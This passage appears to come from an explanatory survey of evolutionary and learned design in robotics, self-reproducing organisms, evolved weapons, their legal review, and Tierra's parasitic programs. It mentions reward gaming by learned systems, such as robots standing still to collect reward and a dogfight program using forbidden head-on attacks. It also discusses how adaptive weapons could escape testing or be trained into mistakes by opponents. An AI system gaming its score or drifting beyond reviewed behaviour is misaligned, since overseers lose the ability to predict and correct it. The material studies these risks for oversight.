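The Robot Baby Project, led by Guszti Eiben at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, demonstrated a complete life cycle with only two parents. The researchers combined the genotypes of two modular robots and assembled one offspring by hand. The later Autonomous Robot Evolution project, a collaboration between British universities and the Amsterdam group, aimed to automate more of the work. Its system prints a plastic skeleton, and a robot arm attaches ready-made parts such as wheels, sensors and a computer.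 The new robot then learns to control its body. Both projects keep the production equipment separate from the robots, and Eiben and colleagues also recommend this separation as a safety measure.

### Organisms built from frog cells

Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2020), in *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms*, used evolution to design small living machines called xenobots, after the frog *Xenopus laevis*, which supplied the cells. Each design was a three-dimensional arrangement of small blocks, and each block was either passive, like skin, or contractile, like heart muscle. Each design was scored by how far it was from its starting point after ten seconds. The team ran the search 100 times from different random populations and took the best design from each run.

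The first designs performed well in simulation but were impossible to reproduce in tissue. The team had simulated them on land and let evolution tune the timing of each muscle block. This produced bounding gaits that kept the whole body off the ground for an average of 47 percent of the cycle, whereas real organisms always rested on the bottom of the dish. So the team added buoyancy and drag to the simulator and gave the muscle blocks random timings that mutation couldn't change. The search then had to find shapes that turn uncoordinated contractions into movement in one direction. The new designs touched the ground 93 percent of the time.

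Next, the team ranked the designs by how well they kept moving when the timings were scrambled again. It rejected any that were more than half muscle or had gaps so narrow that living tissue would close them. Researchers built the chosen design by hand. They pressed frog tissue into layers, with heart cells between layers of cells that develop into skin, and shaped it with forceps and a hot wire. The organisms were just under a millimetre long and could live for days or weeks without food.

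The main test used six organisms of one design. Over 27 trials of ten minutes each, they moved in the direction that the simulation had predicted. When the team turned them upside down, they covered significantly less distance, as the simulation had also predicted. This is good evidence that the evolved shape mattered, since a randomly beating lump of muscle should have travelled about as far either way up, but the test covered only one design and one simple behaviour. The team also evolved designs for carrying objects, but demonstrated the carrying only in simulation.

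### Northwestern's legged metamachines

Yu, Matthews and colleagues (2025; final version February 2026), in *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs*, built robots out of smaller robots, called modules. Each module has a central sphere with a rod-like link on either side, and contains its own motor, battery, processor and motion sensors. A module can roll, turn and jump on its own, or serve as a leg, spine or tail in a larger robot.

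The processors are powerful enough to control the modules, but in the experiments a remote computer controlled them for convenience. The modules sent it sensor readings over WiFi 100 times a second and received motor commands 20 times a second. The robots had no cameras, so they couldn't see the ground they were crossing. They sensed only their own posture, rotation and joint movements.

Each module has 18 docking points, and two modules can join at any pair of points in three orientations. After removing duplicates and combinations that collide, the team counted 435 different two-module robots. For N modules the estimate is

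864^(N−1) / N,

which gives about a hundred billion robots for N = 5. Scoring even one of them takes a full training run, because a new body has to learn to walk before anyone can tell how good it is. The search therefore proceeded as follows.

1. The computer generated 500,000 random bodies with up to five modules.
2. A variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that learns to compress data and reconstruct it, learned to describe each body with eight numbers.
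3. Bayesian optimisation chose a set of eight numbers to try next. This method keeps a statistical estimate of the score across the whole space, along with the uncertainty of the estimate, and picks points that look promising or that lie in little-explored regions.
4. The computer converted the eight numbers back into a body, which learned to walk in simulation by reinforcement learning.
5. The average reward over the last tenth of the training became the body's score and updated the estimate, and the search returned to step 3.

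Northwestern University's press release, *evolved robots are born to run and refuse to die* (2026), says the system "bred" new designs by combining or mutating earlier ones. The research paper describes no such step. Bayesian optimisation doesn't maintain a population of parents, and each new body comes from the statistical model instead of from altering a successful design. By the usual definition, the method is not an evolutionary algorithm, although it faces the same problems of imperfect scores and imperfect simulators.

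In all twelve runs of a comparison experiment, the search found bodies that scored higher on its own measure than a four-legged robot the team had designed by hand. The six runs that used the eight-number description did significantly better than the six that searched the raw list of connections. But the compression excluded some bodies. When the team put the hand-designed quadruped through the autoencoder, the output had a longer spine and only one hind leg. The researchers' preferences also influenced the results. The three-module robot they built came from a run that favoured symmetrical, paired legs, while the four- and five-module robots came from runs without this preference.

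The reward had a loophole like those Sims and others had encountered. Robots earned credit for moving smoothly and for not turning, and they could earn both by standing still. The team avoided this by giving less weight to straight movement during the first half of training, until the robots had learned to walk.

To narrow the reality gap, Yu and colleagues varied the simulated friction and weight, first over a small range and then over a wider one after the search had finished. They also imitated the WiFi delay by making the simulated modules carry out the previous command, rather than the current one, half of the time. They then put the trained controllers on the physical robots without further learning.

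The team assembled the best three-, four- and five-module designs and ran them outdoors on gravel, grass, tree roots, leaves, sand, mud and uneven bricks. When someone flipped a robot over with a plank, it twisted itself upright and walked on. The robots could also jump and spin. They needed no retraining outdoors, but the team had trained walking, self-righting and jumping separately. A robot that detected a fall switched to its self-righting program for a fixed time, between 1.5 and 5 seconds depending on the body.

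The damage experiments used the hand-designed quadruped instead of the bodies that the search had found. The team trained separate controllers for the intact robot and for several damaged versions, such as one missing a leg, one missing its hind legs, and a single module on its own. It recorded about 360 million time steps of their movements. A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, then learned from these recordings to choose the next movement, given the last 60 time steps. This single controller could run both the damaged body and the severed modules.

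In simulated tests, the team cut the legs at positions that had not occurred in training. The robot usually travelled further with the new controller than with the original. The new controller also did better in most tests with types of damage absent from training, including the loss of two diagonally opposite legs, the loss of three legs, and motors that had stopped working. This ability came from training on damaged bodies, not from evolution. The robots can't repair themselves or build new modules.

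### Why bodies and controllers are hard to evolve together

A mutation that changes a robot's body also changes the effect of every motor command. For example, the current body might walk at 6 cm/s with a well-adapted controller, while a mutant body could reach 9 cm/s with a controller adapted to it. If the mutant inherits the old controller and manages only 2 cm/s, selection will discard it before a better controller can evolve. Small adjustments to the old controller keep raising the existing body's score, which makes that body harder to displace. The population can therefore settle on one type of body long before it has tried the alternatives. This may be part of what happened in Zurich and Cambridge, though the arm's limitations probably contributed too.

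One solution is to protect new designs. Kriegman and colleagues did this in the xenobot search by arranging competition within and between family lines to preserve diversity. MAP-Elites has a similar effect because a new kind of body doesn't have to compete with the best body of another kind.

Another solution is to let each body learn before it receives a score, as in the metamachine search. This can change which bodies evolve. *The Effects of Learning in Morphologically Evolving Robot Systems* compares simulated evolution with and without learning, averaged over ten runs of each. The robots evolved relatively fewer limbs over the generations without learning, but relatively more with it, and the bodies that evolved with learning were more symmetrical. A plausible explanation is that several limbs are useful only if the controller can coordinate them, so a search without learning favours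 bodies that are easy to control. The drawback is that learning requires more computation. In the metamachine search, each candidate needed 400,000 training steps before it had a score.

### Gradients and language models

Some designers avoid random variation altogether. If a simulator is differentiable, it can calculate how the score would change in response to a slight change in each part of the design. The designer then repeats the update

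θ ← θ + α∇s(θ),

where θ is the list of design parameters, ∇s(θ) is the slope of the score with respect to each of them, and α sets the size of the step. With a thousand parameters, estimating the slope by changing them one at a time would take about a thousand simulations. A differentiable simulator gets all thousand slopes from one simulation and one pass backwards through its calculations.

David Matthews and colleagues used gradients in 2023 to design a soft walking robot, then built it. It covered half its body length per second, according to Popular Science's *AI design for a ‘walking’ robot is a squishy purple glob*. *Shape Your Body* (2026) applies a related approach to several kinds of robot, taking its gradients from a value function, a learned estimate of a robot's future reward.

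Gradients can save a lot of computation, but they need a score that changes smoothly with the design. The score may jump when a foot touches the ground, and there is no gradient between a robot with three modules and one with four. A gradient also shows only the best direction from the current design, so the search can stop at a local optimum. Evolution and Bayesian optimisation don't need gradients, so they can use scores from physical tests, and they can try designs that are far apart. All of these methods are vulnerable to the reality gap, since a gradient can lead towards an error in the simulator as readily as selection can. Comparing the speeds of the finished robots doesn't establish which method is better, because the bodies, materials and tasks differed.

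Language models can also propose robot bodies. *When Search Becomes Memory* (2026) presents Auto-Robotist, which combines a language model's proposals with ordinary genetic mutation. After testing the designs, the system records what it has learned in a permanent library of design skills, which the model uses for its next proposals. An earlier system, LASeR, prompts its language model to reflect on diversity. This might help with the tendency to repeat old designs, which Gurkan and colleagues found in programs. In Debate2Create, cited in *Panini* (2026), several language-model agents debate the design.

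*RoboMoRe* (2025) uses a language model to optimise a robot's body and its reward function together. This could help because a reward that suits one body may suit another badly. But since the reward function changes too, a rising reward is no longer evidence of a better robot, and the designer needs a separate, fixed measure to compare the results.

### How far robots can reproduce

To evolve without people, robots would have to build working copies of themselves, and the copies would have to inherit differences that affect how well they reproduce. The robots would also need a continuing supply of parts and energy. Experiments have achieved some of these things separately, under conditions that people set up.

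Suthakorn and colleagues built a robot from Lego parts that could assemble a working copy of itself from four ready-made sections. The robot found the sections by following lines on the floor, and magnets held them together. The copy's controller already held the same program as the original, so there was no variation for selection to act on. At Cornell University, a machine made of motorised cubes assembled more cubes into a similar structure. *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods* treats such self-assembly from existing parts as the simplest form of self-replication, and as only part of what a machine would need to construct itself fully.

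*Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms* describes a more flexible scheme, in which a basic robot could assemble another like itself, or a larger one. The basic robot moves like an inchworm across a lattice of small blocks and carries one block at a time. It would still work from a kit that includes finished control units, power units and joints.

The Zurich and Cambridge experiments had inherited variation and selection, but the robots couldn't reproduce. The arm built every one of them, and it never changed. Evolution would have stopped if people had switched off the arm or stopped supplying cubes and glue.

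Xenobots have come closest to physical reproduction. In the first experiments, xenobots tended to push loose particles into piles. Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021), in *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, found that clusters of frog cells can do the same with loose cells, and that the piles can become new clusters that look and move like the originals. The clusters could do this without being specifically evolved for it or genetically modified. The team then used AI to search for parent shapes that would replicate better, and a researcher built the resulting C-shaped parents by hand. In the Wyss Institute's *Team builds first living robots—that can reproduce*, Sam Kriegman said that the line from these parents continued as far as great-great-grandchildren.

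This is real reproduction, but it falls well short of evolution. The organisms needed a supply of loose stem cells. The offspring of a C-shaped parent was a ball, so the shape that made the parent better at reproducing wasn't passed on. Without inheritance of that kind, selection can't accumulate improvements across generations. In 2020 Kriegman and colleagues described the organisms' naturally limited lifespan as a safety feature. That would offer less protection if later versions could reproduce indefinitely, because the lineage could continue after each individual died.

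None of these experiments produced a population of physical robots that could keep evolving after people stopped supplying it. For electromechanical robots, the main obstacle is manufacturing. These robots could not make motors, batteries or computer chips from raw materials, and such parts come from large supply chains that people run. Living cells avoid part of this problem because they grow and divide by themselves, but xenobots cannot feed themselves or pass on their design.

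## Weapons and combat: published studies, testing and legal review

Military researchers have used evolutionary search since at least the 1990s, for much the same reasons as other engineers. In the published studies, the search varies a weapon's hardware, its flight path or an aircraft's tactics. Almost all of this work took place in simulation.

### Missile hardware and flight paths

Around 2000, Anderson, Burkhalter and Jenkins used a genetic algorithm to produce preliminary designs for an interceptor, a missile that hits a fast-moving target in the air. Twenty-nine variables described each candidate's features, including its motor, outer shape and autopilot. The search varied them all at once, whereas specialists often design such parts separately and then adjust them to fit together. Linked computer models estimated how each complete missile would fly.

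The study had four main goals, which partly conflicted. A designer can merge several goals into one score by giving each a weight, but then has to decide in advance how much of one goal to give up for another. Anderson and colleagues avoided this with a Pareto method, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. A design a dominates a design b if

fᵢ(a) ≥ fᵢ(b) for every goal i, and fⱼ(a) > fⱼ(b) for at least one goal j,

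where fᵢ is the score on goal i. The search favours designs that no other design dominates. For example, if three cars score (8, 3), (5, 5) and (4, 4) for economy and comfort, the second dominates the third, but neither of the first two dominates the other. The search keeps both, and a person chooses between them at the end.

Each added goal makes it less likely that one design dominates another. If the scores on d goals are independent, one random design dominates another with probability 1/2^d, so the chance that neither dominates is 1 − 2/2^d, which is one half for two goals and seven eighths for four. Goals in real design problems are rarely independent, but searches with many goals still tend to end with a large set of compromises. In the interceptor study, the search found two types of outer shape that performed about equally well.

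A result like this helps engineers decide, at the start of a project, which kinds of design to study more closely. It can't show that any of the missiles would work, because they existed only in the linked models. With 29 variables to adjust, the search had many ways to find designs whose performance the models overestimated.

Evolutionary search can also run while a weapon is in use. Hughes (2002), in *Evolutionary Guidance for Multiple Missiles*, proposed an evolutionary algorithm that plans routes for a group of missiles during flight by repeatedly adjusting the intermediate points each missile flies through. The search can account for several objectives and constraints, and Hughes argues that evolutionary algorithms cope well with noise and uncertainty. The paper gives simulated example flights of a boost-glide missile, which a rocket accelerates before it glides. These examples demonstrate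 the idea but can't establish how often the planner would fail.

The interceptor search ended before anyone could have built a missile from it, so engineers could have inspected and tested the final result. Hughes's scheme produces its final result, a route, only once the missile is in the air, so engineers can test the planner beforehand but not the route.

### Searching for fighter tactics

A new aircraft may be capable of manoeuvres that no pilot has tried. In *Classifier systems in combat*, Smith, Dike and colleagues (2000) used evolution to look for such manoeuvres in simulation. They focused on advanced fighters that can fly at a high angle of attack, with the nose pointing well above the direction of travel.

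Their method was based on the learning classifier system, which also originated with John Holland. It evolves a population of rules, each pairing a condition with an action. In the classic version, conditions are strings of 0, 1 and #, where # matches either digit. Suppose a household robot describes its situation with three bits, which record whether it is dark, whether the battery is low and whether the floor is wet. The condition 1#0 matches whenever it is dark and the floor is dry, whatever the battery level. When several rules match, the system chooses one and carries out its action. Rules used in successful runs gain credit, and a genetic algorithm breeds new rules from those with the most credit.

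Each candidate in such a population is one rule in a controller. A rule's value may depend on what other rules do before and after it, so it is hard to work out how much each one contributes. But people can read the rules, which helps them understand a manoeuvre that the search has found.

Both opponents learned in this stage of the project, which made it a form of coevolution. An aircraft that trains against a fixed opponent may learn only to exploit that opponent's habits. If both sides learn, they may discover tactics that work against more opponents, but a rising win rate becomes harder to interpret because it can also mean that the other side has got worse.

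In *Adaptive Artificial Enemy for Embedded Simulation* (2010), Harrison, Worden and colleagues at Lockheed Martin point out that computer-controlled enemies in military training tend to do similar things at similar times. They proposed genetic programming and classifier systems to make the enemies adapt. Adaptation is less dangerous in training because nobody is firing real weapons, but an enemy that learned to win through a fault in the simulator could still teach trainees bad habits.

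### ALPHA

The best-known evolved air-combat program is ALPHA, which controls simulated unmanned combat aircraft. *Beyond video games* (Reilly, 2016), a University of Cincinnati press release, describes its development by Psibernetix, which Nick Ernest founded after completing a doctorate at the university. The Air Force Research Laboratory sponsored the work.

ALPHA uses fuzzy logic, a way of writing control rules with everyday terms instead of sharp limits. An ordinary rule might make a car brake whenever the car ahead is less than 30 metres away, so it would brake at 29 metres but not at 31. A fuzzy rule might count 30 metres as "close" to degree 0.5 and 20 metres to degree 0.8, and the car would brake harder as the gap shrank.

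The difficulty is the number of rules. A controller with n inputs, each described by m terms, needs a rule for each of the m^n combinations. A hundred inputs with three terms each would need about 5 × 10^47 rules. A fuzzy tree splits the problem into small decisions and passes their results upwards. If each decision combines two inputs, a hundred inputs need 99 decisions with nine rules each, or 891 rules. However, each decision passes on only a summary, so the tree may lose patterns that depend on the exact values of many inputs. The people who design the tree therefore determine much of what the search can find.

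A genetic algorithm fills in the tree. *Learning of Intelligent Controllers for Autonomous Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicles* (2014) describes LETHA, an earlier system of this kind, in which the algorithm created the rules and adjusted the meaning of their terms, such as the distance at which "close" begins. According to Reilly, ALPHA's training started with many random versions, which competed against a version that people had tuned by hand. The more successful ones were bred with each other until one version performed best. The training ran on a $500 home computer. Gene Lee, a retired US Air Force colonel and combat instructor, gave tactical advice that the team put directly into the rules, so the search didn't have to discover everything.

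ALPHA first beat a program that the Air Force laboratory had been using for research. In October 2015 Lee flew against ALPHA in a simulator. He never scored a kill, and it shot him down every time. He called it "the most aggressive, responsive, dynamic and credible AI I've seen to date". ALPHA later beat other experts, even when the team handicapped its aircraft in speed, turning, missiles and sensors.

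These results are good evidence that evolved rules can beat an expert in that simulator. The tests with weaker aircraft make it unlikely that ALPHA won only because of better simulated equipment. It may have won by reacting faster, since it could choose actions for four aircraft in less than a millisecond and Reilly mentions no handicap on its reactions. The release also doesn't give the number of engagements. Ernest said the models of aerodynamics and sensors still had to become more realistic, and the results can't show how ALPHA would have performed in a real aircraft.

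Most of what the public knows about ALPHA comes from people with an interest in its success. Ernest owned the company, the university was publicising a graduate's work, and Lee had contributed to the program he was testing. DSIAC's *Genetic Fuzzy Tree AI Beats Tactical Experts in Combat Simulations* (2016), from a US defence information centre, repeats much of the university's account word for word. The Cincinnati radio station WVXU called the details "somewhat secretive". Ernest claimed less for ALPHA than some of the coverage did, and told the station it was "just a very high-tech controller for a very specific problem".

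The rules may also be easier to check than a neural network. According to *Genetic Fuzzy based Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicle Control*, the 2016 paper on ALPHA, engineers can use formal methods (mathematical proofs about what a program can do) to verify that such controllers follow safety specifications and operating doctrine. But a proof covers only the requirements that someone wrote down.

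### The move to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has since replaced evolution in the most prominent air-combat projects. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16s in guns-only combat. Heron Systems won with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The program then beat an experienced Air Force pilot in all five engagements.

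Heron's program often attacked head-on, which Air Force training rules forbid because of the risk of collision. The contest didn't enforce those rules, so the program wasn't penalised for breaking them. It also received exact information about its opponent's position, which real sensors can't provide. The score was still incomplete and the simulator still imperfect, despite the change in learning method.

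DARPA and the Air Force later installed learned controllers in the X-62A, a modified F-16. In 2023 it flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, while safety pilots sat in the X-62A, ready to take over. According to DARPA, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. These flights were a much harder test than ALPHA's, because ALPHA's published results all come from a simulator.

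The method changed partly because reinforcement learning can use more of the information in each simulated fight. An evolutionary algorithm normally gives a controller one score for the whole fight, while a reinforcement learning program can adjust its estimates after individual decisions. Gradients also make it practical to train large neural networks. But the contests don't show that reinforcement learning finds better tactics, because ALPHA's fights involved missiles and the AlphaDogfight programs used only guns, in different simulators and against different pilots. Some reinforcement learning systems also train against a population of earlier and rival versions of themselves, which is close to coevolution.

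Public descriptions of military AI from 2025 and 2026 rarely mention evolutionary search. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses autonomy in the American, Russian and Ukrainian forces without mentioning it. According to CSIS, drones now carry out about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine. Ukrainian forces routinely use AI to recognise targets and help drones navigate, and Russia has come closest to a drone that can complete a whole mission by itself. Both sides developed their battlefield software to meet the needs of front-line units. This involves much trial and error, but people choose and make the changes.

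Academic researchers still apply evolutionary algorithms to problems such as planning routes for drones. Contractors may also use them without announcing it, since ordinary engineering software often includes a genetic algorithm. Published papers on missiles or fighter aircraft are therefore a poor guide to how often companies use the method.

Classified work is an even larger gap. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a Pentagon spokesperson saying the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. The shortage of recent papers on evolved weapons could mean military researchers have lost interest in the method or have stopped publishing.

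Published research can serve purposes the researchers never intended. In 2022, for example, researchers reported that reversing a toxicity score had turned a drug-discovery search towards harmful molecules. Their system used a generative model, which produces new examples resembling its training data, rather than evolution. Weapons reviews would not normally cover such general design software, because they apply to weapons and the ways of using them.

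### Legal review of new weapons

The main international rule on reviewing weapons is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, the state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers ask, for example, whether soldiers can direct the weapon at a specific military target and whether it causes unnecessary suffering.

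The duty is the same whether an engineer or an algorithm designed the weapon. The word "method" also extends the duty to how forces use their weapons. An air force that adopted an evolved tactic might therefore have to review the tactic even if its aircraft and missiles stayed the same.

Article 36 depends heavily on the good faith of governments, because each state reviews its own weapons by whatever procedure it chooses and doesn't have to publish the result. The United States never ratified the protocol, so it has no treaty obligation to follow the article, but it does carry out legal reviews under its own rules.

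The United States has the most detailed public rules on autonomy in weapons. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version, counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. Unless it is exempt, such a weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development begins and a second approval at the same level before forces can use it. Exempt weapons include some that defend bases or vehicles under an operator's supervision. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

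Most of the studies described so far would have taken place before the first approval was required. Outside the largest programmes, formal development starts only after the preliminary design review, and by then a search may already have determined the basic shape of the weapon. The officials would see the result, but they might not see the thousands of rejected candidates or the simulator faults that engineers had found and fixed.

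The testing requirements are better suited to evolved designs. Tests must be realistic and include adaptive opponents who take countermeasures, and testers must analyse unanticipated emergent behaviour. For an evolved weapon, they also could not rely on the simulator that scored the candidates, because the search may have exploited its errors. The directive also requires technologies that the relevant staff can audit and explain. ALPHA's written rules would probably meet this requirement more easily than Thompson's circuit, in which some cells affected the output without any wired path to it.

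Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) accepts that the directive shows a serious effort to guide testing and use, but calls it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. Applying such rules also requires staff, and Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office responsible for overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026.

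The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days from 5 June 2026 to update the directive, and ordered yearly reviews after that. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of military AI, but also for systems that people can monitor and correct. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego asked how the Pentagon would protect American and allied forces from unintended harm if it rewrote the policy so quickly.

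Analysts disagree about how much to change the Pentagon's definitions of autonomous weapons. CSIS wants them to include software that selects targets and commands other weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for tightening the existing definitions. The choice would matter for an evolved planner that assigns targets to a group of drones. Under CSIS's wording, the planner would clearly count as an autonomous weapon if it chose targets without an operator.

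### Frozen and adapting weapons

The most important question for a reviewer is whether the search has finished. Suppose that a controller x₀ passes every test, and that an update rule U then changes it after each mission, using the data d from that mission:

x₁ = U(x₀, d₁), x₂ = U(x₁, d₂), and so on.

A frozen design has no such rule. Forces use the same x₀ that the testers examined, so the test results remain valid as long as the conditions of use resemble those of the tests. This also holds for an evolved design, because engineers can test what a missile does without knowing how its designer arrived at the shape. Tests may miss rare failures, as they may with any complicated weapon.

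After a weapon's design is frozen, opponents develop countermeasures, and forces start to use the weapon in places and for purposes that the testers didn't consider. The directive therefore requires programmes to monitor changes in the environment, the data inputs and how forces use the weapon. A frozen controller may perform worse as conditions change, which is the main argument for letting it adapt.

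When a weapon adapts during use, tests done before deployment cover only the original version. After fifty missions, the forces are using a version that those tests didn't cover. The cautious solution is to test each new version before anyone uses it, but the weapon then has to stay fixed between tests, so it adapts much more slowly. If the conflict changes faster than the testers can work, commanders will be under pressure to skip tests.

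Reviewers could instead test the update rule by running it on many simulated sequences of missions and examining the resulting controllers. Engineers might know roughly what data to expect for a factory robot, but in war the enemy supplies part of the data. An opponent who understood the update rule could behave in ways that trained the weapon to make a particular mistake, and would have a strong reason to choose a sequence the testers had not simulated.

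Fixed limits offer partial protection. A separate program that the update rule can't alter could end a mission after a set time or keep the weapon inside a set area. Reviewers can test such limits once and rely on them for later versions, if the weapon can't bypass them. But the weapon could still make bad decisions within those limits, such as attacking the wrong vehicle.

Selection in the field would also depend on a fitness function that nobody had chosen. Suppose an army wants more capable drones and copies the software of those that return from their missions, which selects for returning rather than for capability. At first, a tenth of the drones carry a variant that avoids danger by turning back early, and 90 percent of these cautious drones return, compared with 60 percent of the others. Each round of copying multiplies the ratio of cautious drones to ordinary ones by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5.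 The ratio starts at 1 to 9, and after six rounds the cautious variant makes up about 56 percent of the fleet.

The route planner that Hughes proposed falls between a fixed design and one that adapts in use. Its output differs on every flight, but in its simplest form it keeps nothing from one flight to the next. Testers can run it in many simulated situations, and the program they test is the same one that flies later missions. It could still produce a bad route in a situation they missed, but its errors wouldn't accumulate across flights.

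| Arrangement | What changes after review | What reviewers can test |
|---|---|---|
| The search ends before fielding | Nothing in the design | The finished weapon |
| A fixed planner searches during each mission | The plan | The planner, in a sample of situations |
| The weapon keeps what it learns | The controller | The first version, the update rule and any fixed limits |

The American directive has no separate category for weapons that learn in use and covers them under its rules on modifications. A changed weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, targets or operating conditions "substantially differ" from those of the approved weapon, so much that the original approval no longer covers it. Because the comparison is with the approved weapon rather than the previous version, small changes to an evolving weapon can add up to a substantial difference even if none would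 require a review by itself.

However, the directive's glossary doesn't define "system algorithms". If an update rule stays the same and only changes the numbers in a neural network, a developer could argue that the algorithm is still the one officials approved. An official could reply that those numbers determine what the weapon does. The wording allows both readings, but the official's makes more sense as a safety rule.

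The testing rules are stricter. After the initial operational tests, "any further changes to the system" must undergo appropriate testing to ensure that critical safety features still work. The testers must identify new operating states, and the Pentagon's test director can require additional tests for each one. A weapon that changed itself on every mission would need almost continuous testing. Taken literally, these rules make unsupervised adaptation in the field impractical, even though the directive doesn't ban it.

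Before a weapon is fielded, tests must also show that the military can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This is sensible, since a weapon with a known fault will repeat it until somebody changes the software. But the same ability lets a team introduce new faults quickly. The scale of the software changes in the X-62A flights gives an idea of how much retesting an active programme can need.

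### Predictability and the Geneva decision

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) bases much of its position on predictability. Before an attack, commanders must judge whether the target is military and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. They can't do this without a reasonable idea of what the weapon will hit. Since 2021 the ICRC has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, a ban on those that target people, and restrictions on the rest. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that users of such weapons will probably not know who or what the weapons will strike, or when and where.

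A weapon that learned in the field would have difficulty meeting this standard, because its behaviour would depend on data that didn't exist when the commander or reviewer made a judgement. An evolved design that has been frozen could meet it, but freezing isn't enough, because a fixed program that waits for an object matching a stored description may still strike at a time and place its user didn't foresee.

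The White House memorandum is more optimistic about military AI, and presents it as a way to carry out precise operations that minimise harm to civilians. Tests could support that claim for a weapon whose design is fixed. If the weapon keeps adapting, the evidence would come from an earlier version, and an advocate would have to show that the updates had preserved its precision.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of arms. According to a United Nations transcript, the convention's expert group adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after three years of work. On 21 November, countries at a conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they agreed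 to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to making it binding.

About 100 countries had supported binding rules, while major arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel, opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement, but the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

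The decision creates no new duty to test or review weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the negotiators also have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. The American definition covers both weapons that adapt and weapons that don't. If the negotiators adopted a similar one, they would need a further rule for changes after approval. Until they agree on such a rule, each government will decide for itself when a weapon has changed enough to need another review.

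## Experiments with programs that compete or copy themselves

Tierra is a simulated computer in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time. Thomas Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, built it to study evolution without a designer scoring the programs. A program became common by leaving more copies than its neighbours. Drone software would spread in a similar way if an army copied the software from whichever drones returned. Each run described in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) started with a single hand-written program of 80 instructions that could only copy itself. The simulator mutated programs by flipping bits at random. Once memory was about 80 percent full, it began deleting programs, generally the oldest first, though programs that made errors were deleted sooner.

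### Parasites in Tierra

To reproduce, the original program searched memory for the patterns that marked its own beginning and end, and subtracted one address from the other to get its length. It then reserved a free block of that length and ran a copying routine, which filled the block one instruction at a time. In one case, a single flipped bit turned the pattern in front of the copying routine into the pattern that marks the end of a program. The mutant therefore measured its length as 45 instructions instead of 80, and its offspring contained only the first 45, which did not include the copying routine.

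Such an offspring could not reproduce alone. But Tierra allowed programs to run code in another program's memory, though not to write to it. When the short program searched for a copying routine, it found and used the one in a nearby full-length program. These parasites usually appeared within a few million instructions, which took less than an hour on Ray's laptop. They did well while hosts were plentiful. When hosts became scarce, most parasites were too far from a copying routine to reproduce, so they died off and the hosts recovered.

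An arms race followed, in which some programs of 79 instructions resisted the parasites and a parasite of 51 instructions got round the resistance. "Hyper-parasites" then evolved that exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine kept control and replaced the parasite's record of its own position and length with the hyper-parasite's. From then on, the parasite's processor time went into copying the hyper-parasite. This drove the parasites to extinction. The survivors evolved into shorter programs that could reproduce only next to others like themselves. Cheaters of 27 instructions later invaded these groups too.

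Ray hadn't planned any of this, and he wrote the first program just to debug the simulator. But his rules made parasites possible by letting programs run each other's code. Without that, the 45-instruction program could not have copied itself.

Some communities died out completely. The simulator typically introduced one error per 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so an 80-instruction program averaged one error every 12 to 31 copies. In two long runs, the programs grew to between 700 and 1,400 instructions while the error rate stayed the same. A 1,000-instruction program averaged one error every 1 to 2.5 copies, and soon hardly any program could produce a working copy of itself.

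Later experiments started without a hand-written ancestor. In *Computational Life* (2024), programs that copy themselves arose from random code through mutation and chance interactions, and quickly took over. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026) added arithmetic problems to a similar system of random 32-byte programs. Copying and problem-solving evolved together, and the pressure to solve problems made compact copying routines appear sooner. People still had to design the virtual machine and decide how programs could interact.

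### An arms race in Core War

Ray noted that the programs in Core War, a programming game from 1984, could copy themselves but not evolve. The game pits programs called warriors against each other in a circular memory, usually of 8,000 cells, and the computer runs one instruction from each in turn. A warrior can overwrite its opponent's code with an instruction that ends any process that runs it. The last warrior running wins. Some warriors overwrite memory cells blindly, some scan for opponents first, and some copy themselves to many places so that they are harder to eliminate.

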